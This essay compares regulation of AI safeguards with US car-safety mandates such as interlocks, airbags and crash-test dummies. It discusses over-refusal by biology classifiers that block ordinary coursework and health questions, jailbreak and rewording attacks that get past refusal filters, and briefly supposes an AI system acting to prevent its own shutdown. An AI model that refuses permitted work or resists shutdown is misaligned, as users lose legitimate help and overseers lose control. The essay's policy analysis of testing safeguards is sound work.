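Wrongly blocking an AI request usually does less harm than wrongly stopping a car from starting. A sober driver whose car won't start may need a taxi or be stuck. A Fable 5 user whose request is blocked normally gets an answer from Anthropic's previous best generally available model. But developers using Anthropic's API get no answer to a blocked request unless they have set up a fallback. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for biology requests that its classifier blocks before any answer, so a developer can pay for a mistaken refusal.

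The cost rises when an agent works through a long task, since each step can set off the filter:

chance of finishing = (1 − chance of a false block at each step) ^ number of steps

If a safeguard wrongly blocks 2 per cent of an AI agent's steps, and the blocks are independent, the agent will finish a 50-step task without interruption only 36 per cent of the time. In LatchBio's ordinary biology tests, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. A breath sensor that checks the driver only at the start of a trip doesn't interrupt a trip under way. Defenders in the middle of a cyberattack are probably the closest match to a driver stranded by a false reading, because they need help at once.

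A drunk driver may disable a sensor, but people who want to misuse an AI model can also study its filter and change their requests to avoid detection, and a technique that works for one can spread quickly to others. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on its cybersecurity classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards generally. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic says preventing all of them is probably impossible. A catch rate measured at launch can therefore become outdated, so a developer has to keep some safety margin for attacks it has not seen, and that margin blocks some harmless requests near the boundary.

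One successful biological attack could kill more people than many years of drunk driving, but the harm is harder to estimate because an attack may never happen. An attacker blocked by one company's model may also turn to another's, and the most permissive model in the BioTIER study answered 95 per cent of the prompts it should have refused. Anthropic's case for strict safeguards is strongest for abilities that only its best model has, and weaker for the coursework questions that its launch filter also caught and Opus 4.8 answered anyway.

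A company can retune a filter in weeks. Anthropic needed about two months to undo most of its overblocking of everyday biology, whereas a badly calibrated sensor could annoy drivers for the life of the car. Starting with a strict filter is therefore much more reasonable in AI than in cars, where Congress ended the 1974 interlock after barely a year. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, the blogger Cremieux imagines a rule holding every new model to Fable 5's launch filters, which would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The scenario is speculative, but it shows what would go wrong if a law fixed a filter at its first, crudest setting.

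Quick changes can also weaken safeguards. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models within weeks, the refusal rate for dangerous prompts had dropped by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate held steady.

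## Whether the requirement can be written as a repeatable test

The error rates for alcohol detectors and AI filters come from companies, researchers and rough calculations, each with a different method. A legal requirement needs one method that gives the maker and the regulator the same answer before the product goes on sale. NHTSA's first airbag rule failed on this point in 1972.

### The airbag rule and the crash dummy

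In March 1971 NHTSA issued a standard that required cars to protect people in a crash even if they had not buckled up. By August 1975 every new car would have to pass frontal, angled, side and rollover tests. The result would depend mostly on measurements from instruments in seated dummies. Chest deceleration could not exceed 60 times the acceleration of gravity, except for very brief peaks, and the load on the upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds. Carmakers could choose how to meet the standard, but they all said that only an airbag could do it.

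Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers asked a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, to overturn the standard. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), Judge John Peck rejected their main argument, that NHTSA could require only devices that were ready to install. A House committee had refused to tie safety standards to the industry's pace of innovation, and Peck thought such a limit would bring back the situation Congress passed the Safety Act to end. Under the ruling, NHTSA still could not demand the impossible or put a company out of business. If a device still needed work as the deadline approached, the agency should consider extending, changing or dropping the requirement. Peck found airbags practicable on the evidence, which included a General Motors plan to fit automatic protection to all its 1975 models.

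The carmakers won their challenge to the test dummy. NHTSA had adopted a specification from the engineering society SAE, which allowed the neck to be stiff or floppy and the chest and head to vary widely. Two laboratories could each build a dummy that met the specification, crash identical cars and get different readings. Peck held that an objective test must produce identical results whenever someone exactly repeats its conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion.

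NHTSA knew about the problem. It defended the dummy only as the best available, while SAE's subcommittee thought the specification should serve as a guide. The agency promised to publish a better specification later, and not to penalise a carmaker whose car passed the company's test but failed the government's because of differences between the dummies. Peck called that assurance "illusory", because officials would still have to judge whether the company had tested properly and whether the dummies had caused the different results.

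Peck concluded that the government can make a company invent a safety device, but cannot make it invent the test for that device at the same time. He told NHTSA to write a proper specification and to postpone the airbag requirement until a reasonable time afterwards.

Judge William Miller dissented. He took "objective" to mean only "measurable", and the limits on chest and leg forces were measurable. He thought NHTSA could issue the limits first and had to give carmakers a full description of the dummy only a reasonable time before the deadline. He argued that test methods improve when a new technology needs them, so insisting on a finished test would delay the airbag until someone perfected the dummy.

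Miller's approach suits technology-forcing better, because companies would know the target early and could help design the test. But a company might spend years designing to a limit and then find that the official dummy gives higher readings than its own. Peck's approach removes that risk but leaves the industry little reason to speed up the test's development.

The ruling indefinitely postponed every option open to carmakers after 15 August 1973 except seat belts with an ignition interlock, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973). Ford asked the court to send that option back to the agency too, since NHTSA had meant to test the front belts with the same dummy. The court refused and applied an older belt standard, which covers things like the strength and width of the webbing. Carmakers therefore had to fit the interlock,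 partly because nobody had properly specified the dummy's neck. Congress abolished the interlock in 1974. An interlock is easy to test because the engine either starts or does not, which made it legally safe but did not make drivers accept it.

### What an official test device has to prove

NHTSA published a much tighter specification in 1973, for a dummy the size of an average man, so the court's ruling explains only a small part of the long wait for compulsory airbags. *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, by Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, describes what the agency has since required of any new dummy. Staff buy several, from more than one manufacturer if possible, take them apart and check every part against drawings that anyone may use freely. They then repeatedly drop the head, bend the neck and strike the chest.

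A crash-test dummy has to be repeatable, giving the same reading each time, and reproducible, giving the same reading as other dummies of its type. NHTSA tested several examples of one type of instrumented lower leg, from different makers, three times each, and set the acceptable range at 10 per cent either side of the average. Two manufacturers' versions of a ten-year-old child dummy weighed 77.15 and 78.08 pounds, against a target of 77.61. If staff find a fault and change the design, they often have to repeat some or all of the earlier tests.

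Work on a crash-test dummy's specifications continues for as long as the dummy is in use. In January 2025, NHTSA was still revising its specifications for a dummy representing a small woman, according to the Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy* (2025).

### A stand-in for a drunk driver

A repeatable test of an alcohol detector needs the equivalent of a crash dummy, because drunk volunteers' alcohol levels differ and keep changing. NHTSA's solution is a proxy device that can give the sensor the same input every time or vary it in a known way. The agency has built a prototype that imitates an impaired person's exhalation.

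Government scientists already do an easier version of this for police breathalysers. The Volpe Center, a Department of Transportation laboratory, built robots that reproduce the temperature, moisture and flow of human breath, according to its *Ensuring Breathalyzers Are Accurate and Able to Withstand Legal Scrutiny* (2026). Between 90 and 95 per cent of the devices manufacturers submit fail at first. The laboratory also retests approved devices after any modification, and its staff have testified in New Jersey and Florida after defendants argued that software updates had disqualified a breathalyser.

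A passive sensor in a car samples whatever air drifts towards it, while a police breathalyser receives breath through a tube. The car sensor's reading could depend on the fan, an open window, the driver's height and the passengers, as well as on the artificial breath from the test machine. The test machine also has to be more consistent than the sensor it checks. DADSS aims for errors of no more than 0.0003 at the legal limit, and a machine whose breaths varied by 0.002 could not show whether a sensor had met that target.

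NHTSA plans to validate the proxy first and then write a test procedure that allows for the effects of the vehicle. For touch sensors, it is still exploring a proxy. No production car has a sensor on which to study the vehicle's effects, and carmakers have little reason to install one before there is a rule. Under Peck's ruling, the agency has to act first. It could fit prototype sensors to a few ordinary cars, but the results might not apply to other cabins.

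Camera systems are further from having a repeatable test. NHTSA says they would need new test tools and protocols, and there is no agreed stand-in for an impaired face. A laboratory could play recordings of drunk volunteers to the camera or build a mannequin with moving eyes, but someone would have to decide whose face to copy and how drunk it should look. A system designed to recognise living people might also ignore the mannequin.

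A robot could steer a car along the same recorded weave every time, so a driving style seems easier to copy. But the algorithm in NHTSA's simulator study needed each driver's normal driving for comparison, so the test would also have to supply normal driving for the robot. Such a test could satisfy Peck's definition and still be a poor guide to how the system responds to real drivers.

### Design, performance and management-based rules

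If a regulator cannot write a test of results, it can write a different kind of rule:

| Form of rule | What it fixes | Car example | When regulators choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The hardware or method itself | The detailed drawings for official crash dummies | They already know a design that works, and inspectors can see whether a product matches it |
| Performance | A result in a stated test | The automatic braking standard | They can measure the result before sale, and several designs might achieve it |
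| Management-based | A duty to plan, document and check the firm's own controls | A 2025 proposal for driverless cars | Nobody can measure the result in advance, and the firm understands its product far better than the regulator |

Design rules are the simplest to enforce, but they become outdated. NHTSA acknowledged in the Federal Register (2026) that many of its standards contain detailed test inputs and hardware requirements suited to the 1970s and 1980s, which can stifle newer technology. Even a performance rule needs some fixed design specifications. Carmakers can be free to choose any restraint only if everyone tests with the same dummy, and NHTSA pointed out in 1971 that it could legally specify the dummy's design in blueprints because the dummy was a measuring instrument, not a product it regulated.

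In January 2025, NHTSA (2025) proposed a management-based programme in which companies running driverless cars would submit a data governance plan and an independent assessment. The agency later withdrew it, as the law firm Sidley reported. The Safety Act defines a safety standard as a minimum level of performance with objective criteria, so the programme would not have been one. NHTSA therefore could not easily replace the alcohol detector requirement with a duty to write plans.

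Plans can also become a substitute for safety. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on studies of past disasters to warn that companies can carry out risk-management routines for their own sake. Boeing, for example, persuaded regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence for the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

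Regulators still want a test for driverless cars. NHTSA (2019) asked for public comment on ways to check cars that lack the manual controls its existing procedures need, including simulation and technical documentation. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now wants tests of driverless cars' "behavioral competencies" that would let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to TTNews. A draft United Nations regulation would instead require an automated system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that this lacks objective measurement criteria. The complaint is fair, because without an agreed way to measure the human driver, no company could know whether its software was good enough.

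### Crash tests and AI benchmarks

The obvious performance standard for an AI model is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a score. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that policymakers expect benchmarks to work like crash tests, but that benchmarks cannot. A car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres per hour should also withstand a slower one, because engineers understand how speed and structure determine the damage. No comparable theory connects a model's score to its later behaviour. A model can score well by picking up on superficial patterns in the questions without learning the task.

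They demonstrated the problem with 160 dangerous requests from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. They gave 11 models each request in 20 slightly different forms and had another AI model grade the 35,200 answers. The changes were as small as switching from lower to upper case or rewording the introduction. Some models refused to describe suicide methods or drug smuggling in one version but gave advice in another. For most models, the safety score differed by at least 5 percentage points, or eight of the 160 requests, between the best and worst forms. For Mixtral 8x7B, the gap reached 20 points.

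All 11 models were open, and the largest had 70 billion parameters, the numerical settings that determine a model's behaviour. The results may therefore not hold for the largest hosted models, whose developers add separate classifiers. The experiment is also stronger evidence against testing only one wording than against benchmarks in general, since a regulator could test 20 wordings and use the worst result.

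The contrast with cars is less sharp than Stanovsky and colleagues suggest. Automatic braking depends on software that must recognise what is in front of the car, and software that works in daylight may fail in the dark. So NHTSA tests at several speeds and in poor light, and its November 2026 proposal also clarifies how much the speed may vary in a test. A performance standard is therefore possible for software that interprets its surroundings. But engineers can list most of what matters to a braking system, such as speed, distance, light and the type of obstacle, whereas nobody can list all the ways to ask a chatbot for something dangerous.

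The carmakers had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of what happens to a human body, but Peck found it unnecessary to decide the point. A benchmark might meet his standard of objectivity more easily than the 1971 dummy. Two laboratories that use the same copy of a model, the same questions, the same settings and the same grading method should get nearly the same score. That score may still be a bad guide to how the model handles a question that is not on the list. If an AI law requires only an objective test, a company could be certain that it complies without anyone knowing whether its model is safe.

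Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate uses instead. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis or legal decisions, would need human oversight and audits of real outputs, while lower-risk ones, such as summarising text, would need warnings and disclaimers. This plan is workable for mistakes but does little about misuse. Someone seeking help with a weapon can use a general-purpose chatbot, where no human can review every chat as it happens and a disclaimer will not deter them.

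### Random samples, attacks and crash data

Statistics can do some of the work that physics does in a crash test. Suppose a company tests randomly chosen requests and finds no failures. At the usual 95 per cent confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of requests tested

If a model handled 300,000 requests without a failure, that would suggest it fails on fewer than one in 100,000. The test doesn't require understanding why the model behaves as it does, but the sample must resemble the requests the model will receive in use. A company that hosts its model can draw such a sample from actual use.

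Sampling can also give a maker something close to the certainty that NHTSA wants. Imagine that a regulator draws 1,000 dangerous requests at random from a published pool, and passes any model that answers no more than 20 of them. The outcome depends on how often the model would answer requests across the whole pool:

| Requests in the pool the model would answer | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% |
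| 2% | 56% |
| 3% | 3% |

A company that gets its failure rate down to 1 per cent can certify its model with little risk, even though it cannot predict which questions will come up. The sample is no longer representative when attackers are involved, because they look for the rare wording that works and reuse it.

Repeated adversarial testing, in which skilled people try to defeat a safeguard, comes closer to what attackers do. It is hard to turn into a standard because the result depends on the testers. Outside teams, for example, reached different results when they tested Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. A regulator could make the exercise repeatable by fixing a list of attacks. If it published the list, developers could train their models to resist exactly those attacks. If it kept the list secret, developers could not know before release whether they would pass. Publishing the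 method of generating attacks but keeping the sample secret would reduce both problems, but the test would still cover only methods that someone already thought of.

Monitoring after release can, in principle, pick up the rest. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) proposes "crash-adaptive" regulation for driverless cars, in which NHTSA would reconstruct each crash using the cars' recorded data and driving simulators, then update its safety standards accordingly. The agency's 2021 reporting order asked companies to describe each crash on a form, even though a driverless car can record a terabyte of data in less than an hour. Fodouop thinks regulators with these tools could control crash risks better than lawsuits can, because the regulators could find out precisely what happened.

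The *Chrysler* ruling gives this idea some legal support. The carmakers had complained that NHTSA kept changing the airbag rule, on which it had issued 24 notices. Peck answered that a standard may evolve through amendments, and that the companies had asked for most of the changes. The larger obstacle is how long it takes to develop the tests. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked the public how to "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of driverless cars, and in 2026 Morrison was still planning to ask for comments on which competencies to test.

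Crash-adaptive regulation would in some ways suit AI better than cars. A company that hosts a model can save the exact request that got past its safeguards and replay it on every later version, which is cheaper and more precise than reconstructing a collision. But the method works only after a failure has happened and someone has noticed it. Fodouop says aviation specialists nicknamed the Federal Aviation Administration a "tombstone agency" because it acted only after people had died. Because the worst AI failures might happen only once, regulators would have to rely on failed attempts to cause harm and on weaknesses that testers found first.

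### Which AI safeguards are easiest to test

| Safeguard | What a test could measure | Repeatable? | Guide to behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown control | Minutes until every listed copy stops | Yes | Good, for the copies on the list |
| Avoiding mistaken refusals | Share of ordinary requests refused | Yes, once the regulator fixes the sample | Fair |
| Refusing known kinds of dangerous request | Share answered, across many wordings | Mostly | Fair for casual users, poor for determined attackers |
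| Resisting unforeseen misuse | Hours of attack before a failure | No | Poor |

A shutdown control is the easiest safeguard to test. An examiner could order a company to stop a model and time how long it takes until the last copy stops answering. The test requires no theory of how the model works, and a company could rehearse until it was sure of passing. The examiner can time only the copies the company knows about, so the standard would also have to require an accurate inventory. A drill would not show whether managers would give the order in an emergency, when stopping the service might cost millions, or whether the shutdown would work if the AI system were acting to prevent it.

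Tests of mistaken refusals are nearly as practical. The main difficulty is agreeing on whose requests count, since the two biology benchmarks that imitated students and working scientists gave very different error rates. A regulator could publish separate samples for coursework, medical questions and professional research, and set a limit for each. For known kinds of dangerous request, it could test randomly drawn requests in many wordings, as in the example of 1,000 requests. The results would go out of date whenever the developer changed the model or the classifier, so the regulator would need to copy the Volpe Center and retest after modifications.

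Resistance to unforeseen misuse is the hardest to test because nobody can write a question about a method that no one has imagined. A management-based duty makes the most sense here, despite Kroll and colleagues' warning about empty routines. A law could require developers to keep searching for weaknesses, pay outsiders to search too, and report what they find. It could also set one measurable requirement, a maximum number of days between a report of a weakness and a working fix. A company might meet that deadline with a patch that blocks only the reported wording, so an inspector would have to try variations.

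## How industry objections to past mandates turned out

When there is no finished product to examine, regulators depend heavily on manufacturers to say what is possible. Airbags are a good test of how far to believe manufacturers, because carmakers and NHTSA argued about airbags for more than 20 years, both sides put forecasts in writing, and every new American car eventually had them. The carmakers were mostly wrong about price, reliability and what buyers would accept. They were right that airbags could kill children, but nobody acted on that warning in time.

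### From the first notice to the Supreme Court

NHTSA's first head, William Haddon, was a public health doctor who preferred protection that asks nothing of the person protected, like chlorine in drinking water. Only about a fifth of motorists wore lap belts. In 1968 a parts supplier, Eaton, Yale & Towne, showed the agency an airbag, according to Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, a history that IIHS supported. (Albaum had been an officer of an insurer that campaigned for airbags, and had sat on the IIHS board.) The deadline then moved repeatedly:

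| Decision | Date for automatic protection |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's first notice, 1969 | January 1972 |
| Proposal, May 1970 | January 1973 |
| First rule, November 1970 | July 1973 for front seats |
| Revisions, 1971–72 | August 1975 |
| Postponement, 1975 | August 1976 |
| Suspension, December 1976 | None |
| New rule, 1977 | 1982 models for large cars, 1984 for all |
| Withdrawal, October 1981 | None |
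| New rule, July 1984 | 1987 models for the first tenth of cars, 1990 for all |
| Act of Congress, December 1991 | Airbags in every car built from September 1997 |

The carmakers' first complaint, that they had too little time, was sound. NHTSA's notice gave them about two and a half years to put an unproven device into every car. Eaton, which stood to sell the air bags, also said that nobody could meet the timetable in the 1970 proposal. Its evidence was less independent than it looks, though, because the carmakers were its main customers.

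Besides objecting, General Motors offered its own schedule in June 1970. It proposed airbags in 150,000 cars in the 1973 model year, capacity for a million the year after, and airbags in all its cars and light trucks by the 1975 model year. NHTSA's revised deadline of August 1975 gave the company almost a year more than it had asked for.

General Motors sold just over 10,000 cars with airbags in the 1974 to 1976 model years. Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, reports that the company had tooled up to build more than 100,000 and charged $225 to $315 for the option. In 1976 the Wall Street Journal found that dealers seldom mentioned the airbag and often talked interested customers out of it. General Motors told Congress that it had given dealers a ten-minute film, advertised in newspapers and sold the option below cost. Abeles also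 blames NHTSA, because postponing the mandate left General Motors selling an expensive feature that its competitors didn't have to offer.

In December 1976 the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, suspended the requirement. He accepted that airbags were technically and economically feasible but expected the public to resist them, and proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars instead. Within months his successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial and issued the 1977 rule, which let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts that wrap around the occupant when the door closes.

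The Reagan administration withdrew that rule in October 1981 because of how carmakers planned to comply with it. In 1977 NHTSA had assumed that 60 per cent of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, nearly all of a kind that owners could detach and leave off, which was the weakest way to comply. The agency reasoned that detached belts would protect nobody, so the rule would cost about $1 billion and achieve little.

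State Farm, an insurer, challenged the withdrawal and won in June 1983 in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*. Justice White wrote that if detachable belts did not work, the logical response was to require airbags, an option NHTSA had not discussed at all. All nine justices agreed on that point. Five of them also held that NHTSA had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. White wrote that an agency may drop a rule because of serious uncertainty, but it has to explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is not looking for more.

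The Supreme Court required the regulator to show that it had examined the industry's position and the alternatives to it, but did not decide who was right about the engineering. That is probably as much as judges can do with a technical objection. Abeles opens the regulatory history with the Court's statement that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost".

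Secretary Elizabeth Dole's 1984 rule did not end the dispute. It still accepted detachable belts, according to a Justice Department brief defending it, and it would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed seat belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers put automatic belts in about six million cars in 1990. Congress settled the dispute in the 1991 highway law by requiring airbags specifically. By then about a third of new cars had a driver's-side airbag, and Abeles thinks airbags would almost certainly have spread without the law.

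### Forecasts and results

NHTSA later paid engineers to take airbag systems apart and price the components, so it is possible to check the forecasts. Abeles gives both in 2002 dollars, as the price to the buyer:

| Source | Cars a year with airbags | Price per car |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors forecast, 1981 | 100,000 | $2,039 |
| Ford forecast, 1982 | 200,000 | $1,476 |
| Ford forecast, 1982 | nearly all | $419 |
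| General Motors forecast, 1982 | nearly all | $344 |
| NHTSA forecast, 1982 | nearly all | $200 |
| Measured, 1988 Ford Tempo, driver's side | 25,000 | $1,233 |
| Measured, 1988 Ford Tempo, driver's side | 350,000 | $390 |
| Measured, 2000 Ford Taurus, driver's side | 250,000 | about $180 |

The comparison is rough because some forecasts do not specify whether they cover one front seat or both. The carmakers' high figures were realistic for small production runs, but in 1982 Ford sold about 1.3 million cars in the United States and General Motors about 3.5 million. Their high price forecasts therefore assumed that they would meet the rule mostly with belts, since only then would they make so few airbags.

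General Motors raised its estimate of the cost of airbags from $206 per car in November 1978 to $581 in March 1979. The first figure assumed it would fit 3.5 million cars a year, and the second assumed 400,000. A Department of Transportation official who reviewed the figures that July gave his memo the subject line "Outrageous Air Bag Costs". NHTSA's forecast of $200 was too low. The Ford Tempo's airbag cost about twice that even at 350,000 cars a year, and prices did not fall to $200 until around 2000.

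As president of Ford in the 1970s, Lee Iacocca argued that airbags would make it harder to compete with imports. In 1988, as head of Chrysler, he announced that all its new cars would have driver airbags by 1990, and he appeared in television advertisements with people who had survived crashes. In the 1990 model year, a third of American makers' cars had airbags, compared with 6 per cent of Japanese makers' cars, so airbags gave domestic companies an advantage for a while. Abeles finds almost no effect on total car sales.

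A Ford advertisement had asked drivers to imagine "an enormous pillow thrust in your face" at 60 miles per hour. But according to Albaum, the Detroit Free Press reported in 1992 that airbags triggered properly more than 99 per cent of the time. Carmakers had also feared ruinous lawsuits, but Chrysler said in 1996 that it had not lost a jury award in 200 cases over allegedly faulty airbags, and General Motors had won 11 of its 12 verdicts.

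The public anger that Coleman expected over airbags never came. In a survey of people who had been in the 215 airbag crashes in North Carolina in 1991, only four did not want an airbag in their next car. Buyers did dislike automatic belts, which makers had favoured because they were cheaper, and those belts had disappeared from new cars by 1995. Coleman may still have been right about 1976, when far fewer buyers cared about safety. The poor sales of General Motors' airbag option are as consistent with his view as with the explanation that dealers were reluctant to sell it.

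Regulators' forecasts of the benefits were much less accurate than the industry's forecasts of cost. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that automatic protection would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By August 2003 more than half the cars and light trucks on the road had two airbags, and by NHTSA's count airbags had saved 12,776 lives in total. The main reason for the gap is probably that people started wearing seat belts, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent. In 1970 NHTSA's head had said he did not think any state legislature would make belt use compulsory, but by 2004, 49 states had. Ford deserves some credit for arguing in 1970 that a good belt, if people wore it, could be as effective as an airbag.

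### The children

Carmakers warned from the start that airbags could kill children. At a public meeting in August 1969, General Motors described a test in which a dummy of a six-year-old was resting against the instrument panel when the airbag went off. The bag threw the dummy back with lethal force. An NHTSA researcher told the same meeting that the worst injury in 40 sled tests with human volunteers had been a bloody nose. In May 1970, Ford reported that an airbag might kill a child standing close to it.

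The danger arose because NHTSA wanted airbags to protect people who would not wear belts. Its standard used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash into a barrier. An unbelted man moves towards the dashboard almost as soon as the car hits something, so the bag has to be large and fill within about 40 milliseconds, before he reaches the car's interior. The bag hits anyone already close to it, such as a short driver or a child thrown forward by braking, while it is still expanding. The courts had made NHTSA specify its dummy precisely, and carmakers designed their airbags to protect a person of that size.

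According to Albaum, carmakers withdrew the objection more than once, saying that they had solutions. When buyers began to want passenger airbags in the early 1990s, no manufacturer cited the danger to children as a reason not to sell them. But in 1992 the industry's trade association asked NHTSA to require a label warning that an airbag could kill someone very close to the steering wheel. IIHS opposed the request, partly because it thought the association had not shown that the label was needed. Carmakers had been making doubtful objections for two decades, which probably made this sound warning easy to dismiss.

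By June 1998 airbags had killed 105 people in the United States, most of them in low-speed crashes that they should have survived. Thirty of the 40 drivers killed were women. The 65 passengers included 48 children, 40 of them apparently unrestrained, and 13 infants, 10 of them in rear-facing seats that put the baby's head next to the bag. Abeles reports 231 deaths between 1990 and 2003, including 142 children and infants.

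In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers use a gentler test for unbelted occupants, which allowed them to reduce the force of airbag inflation in most 1998 models, typically by 20 to 35 per cent. Congress ordered a permanent solution in June 1998, and NHTSA issued the advanced-airbag rule in May 2000. The rule added tests with dummies representing a small woman and children aged one, three and six, and carmakers phased in the new airbags from September 2003. Many of the new systems adjust or switch off the passenger airbag according to who is in the seat. IIHS reported that airbag inflation had killed more than 290 people by 2008, nearly nine in ten of them in vehicles built before 1998. Campaigns to put children in the back seat also helped reduce deaths.

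Airbags saved about 55 lives for every person they killed up to 2003, but most of those killed were children and most of those saved were presumably adults. The delay in requiring airbags probably did more harm overall than the airbags did. If airbags in every car saved 3,000 lives a year, a third of what NHTSA forecast in 1980, a ten-year delay would have led to about 30,000 more deaths. Mashaw and Harfst give no estimate, and the true number is uncertain because more adults and children rode unbelted in the early 1980s, so airbags might have both saved and killed more people.

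*Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a 2026 blog post about industry resistance to regulation, argues that companies deny the harm, claim the evidence is uncertain, trust the market and then find that compliance is cheaper than they predicted. The last step fits the price of airbags well. The post applies the pattern to technology companies and concludes that the burden of proof is now on those who trust the market. But the car industry's warning about the danger of airbags to children was correct despite its long record of exaggeration, and a regulator that followed the post's rule would have dismissed it.

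### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to keep the model from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't meet these requirements.

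Objections to the bill came from several directions:

- OpenAI wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate these risks instead.
- Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, argued that the law should punish people who misuse a model, not those who build it, and that the shutdown rule could in effect ban open models.
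- Meta, which publishes models for anyone to download, said the liability would deter such releases.
- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else might switch off.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had already amended it to answer the shutdown objection. The final shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so developers did not have to be able to recall downloaded models. Critics who kept calling it a kill switch for open models were describing an earlier draft. The amendment did not resolve Meta's concern about liability, because the duty of care still covered what other people made from a published model.

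Anthropic also objected, but in July 2024 it listed the changes it wanted, such as having the state concentrate on punishing actual catastrophes instead of policing developers' precautions beforehand. Wiener adopted many of the changes in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he said the company was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, also said that California should probably pass the bill.

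Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. An early version had covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as the largest ones, but legislators removed that clause under political pressure. Opponents had helped to weaken the bill, and that weakness became a reason to reject it, as had happened with detachable belts in 1981.

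A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but has no shutdown requirement. The bill drew on a report by an expert group, co-led by Li, that Newsom had commissioned after the veto. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

### Which predictions anyone can check

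Newsom and other critics were right about the threshold. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of 10²⁶ calculations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A model could therefore exceed the computing threshold and still fall outside the bill because it cost too little to train. Developers also learned to do more with less computing. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 dropped the cost test but kept the same computing threshold. Newsom accepted it, which suggests that the threshold was not his decisive objection, although a badly placed threshold does less harm in a disclosure law than in one that imposes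 liability.

Because the bill never took effect, nobody can check OpenAI's prediction that engineers would leave or Meta's that companies would release fewer open models. If companies stay in California under SB 53, that will be little evidence of what they would have done under a law with a shutdown duty and a standard of care. The bill's supporters also cannot show that it would have prevented any harm.

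A company that runs a model on its own servers can already stop answering requests, so the shutdown duty would mainly have required it to keep that ability working and plan for its use. Developers that publish their models could switch off only the copies they ran themselves. The serious dispute was therefore about liability, though the argument over a kill switch tended to draw attention away from it.

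### Signs of a delaying objection

A regulator can learn from asking what would satisfy an objector. Anthropic named its conditions for SB 1047 and softened its position when Wiener met many of them. OpenAI asked for federal law, which Wiener, a state senator, could not provide, and he pointed out that the company's letter did not criticise any particular provision. But a stated condition is of little use unless the regulator holds the company to it. General Motors got more time than it had requested in 1970 and still did not deliver, perhaps because by then it had reason to expect further postponements.

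A rival that already complies is stronger evidence that a mandate is feasible, as Honda's engine was for the 1975 emission limits. Mercedes-Benz began selling driver airbags in the United States in 1984, which showed that they worked on the road. Mercedes charged $800 to $900 for the option, so its sales did not show that buyers of ordinary cars could afford airbags. The Tempo, one of Ford's cheapest cars, was a better test of that, and the federal government helped by buying more than 5,000 of them with airbags. Ford said that it lost money even at $815 per airbag, which is plausible given how few it was making.

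It also helps to check whether a company objecting to a mandate offers the feature elsewhere. General Motors had already sold working airbags when it gave its highest cost estimates. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a voluntary promise. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a stated level. A company that had made that promise would have difficulty arguing that a written safety plan is unworkable, though it could still consistently object to being sued over one.

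Regulators should also check whether a cost forecast assumes that the rule will fail. The airbag estimates did, and NHTSA could see this at the time because it had the production volumes. A regulator can ask every objector for an estimate that assumes the whole industry complies fully.

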